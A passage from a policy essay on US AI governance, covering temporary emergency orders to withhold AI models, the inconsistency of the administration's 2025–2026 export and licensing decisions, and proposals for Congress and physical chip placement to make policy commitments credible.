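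The government could instead issue the temporary order immediately and let it lapse after 72 hours unless evaluators confirmed the threat. In a false alarm, the health ministry would lose three days of service, at a cost of about $50 million in the earlier example, compared with $300 million for a shutdown as long as June's. The evaluators would need test results for the model from before the emergency. Rasser notes that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff.

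No set of rules will cover every emergency, so the president would probably keep some power to act outside them, which would make customers trust the promise a little less. A president who believed that a decisive takeoff had begun would probably break the promise anyway. The rules would be most useful in lesser scares like the one in June, when waiting for evidence carries little risk and a hasty cut-off would do a lot of harm.

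### Whether governments can hold a conditional strategy steady

Under a conditional strategy, officials do one thing now and switch to another if the evidence changes. The US record in 2025 and 2026 is discouraging. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, then brought in different restrictions 18 months later. It allowed H200 sales to China while trying to stay ahead of China. By May 2026, a couple of months after the administration had proposed light regulation, some officials wanted to regulate AI like a drug, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).

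In June the president signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence for Anthropic's models. The administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners and approved a broad launch in July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Policy may soon change again. In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026).

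A conditional strategy is supposed to change, so reversals alone do not show that it has failed. But officials had not said in advance what evidence would change their minds, so foreign customers could not tell whether a reversal was a response to new evidence or the result of lobbying or a personal feud. The Center for American Progress also worries that secret approvals could let a president favour a company his family had invested in.

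Inconsistent policy harms every package. A sprint needs years of steady funding, and exporters need customers who expect deliveries to continue. Open release is harmed least because a later government cannot undo it. Inconsistency may harm the hedge most, since partners must believe that officials will use a dangerous power sparingly for many years.

Congress could make the hedge steadier by putting the procedure for withholding models into law. Rasser and the Center for American Progress want Congress to authorise temporary restrictions that courts can review. Rasser would also give the agency's leaders fixed terms. Regulators could set the technical thresholds, which will need frequent updating. Customers could enforce the law in court, though it would not stop a determined president.

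Physical arrangements are harder to reverse. A cluster built in Texas stays there after an election, and an American operator in Qatar can keep control of its machines under the next president. A government that doubts that its policies will stay consistent should therefore rely more on where the chips are and who runs them, and less on promises about what later officials will do.
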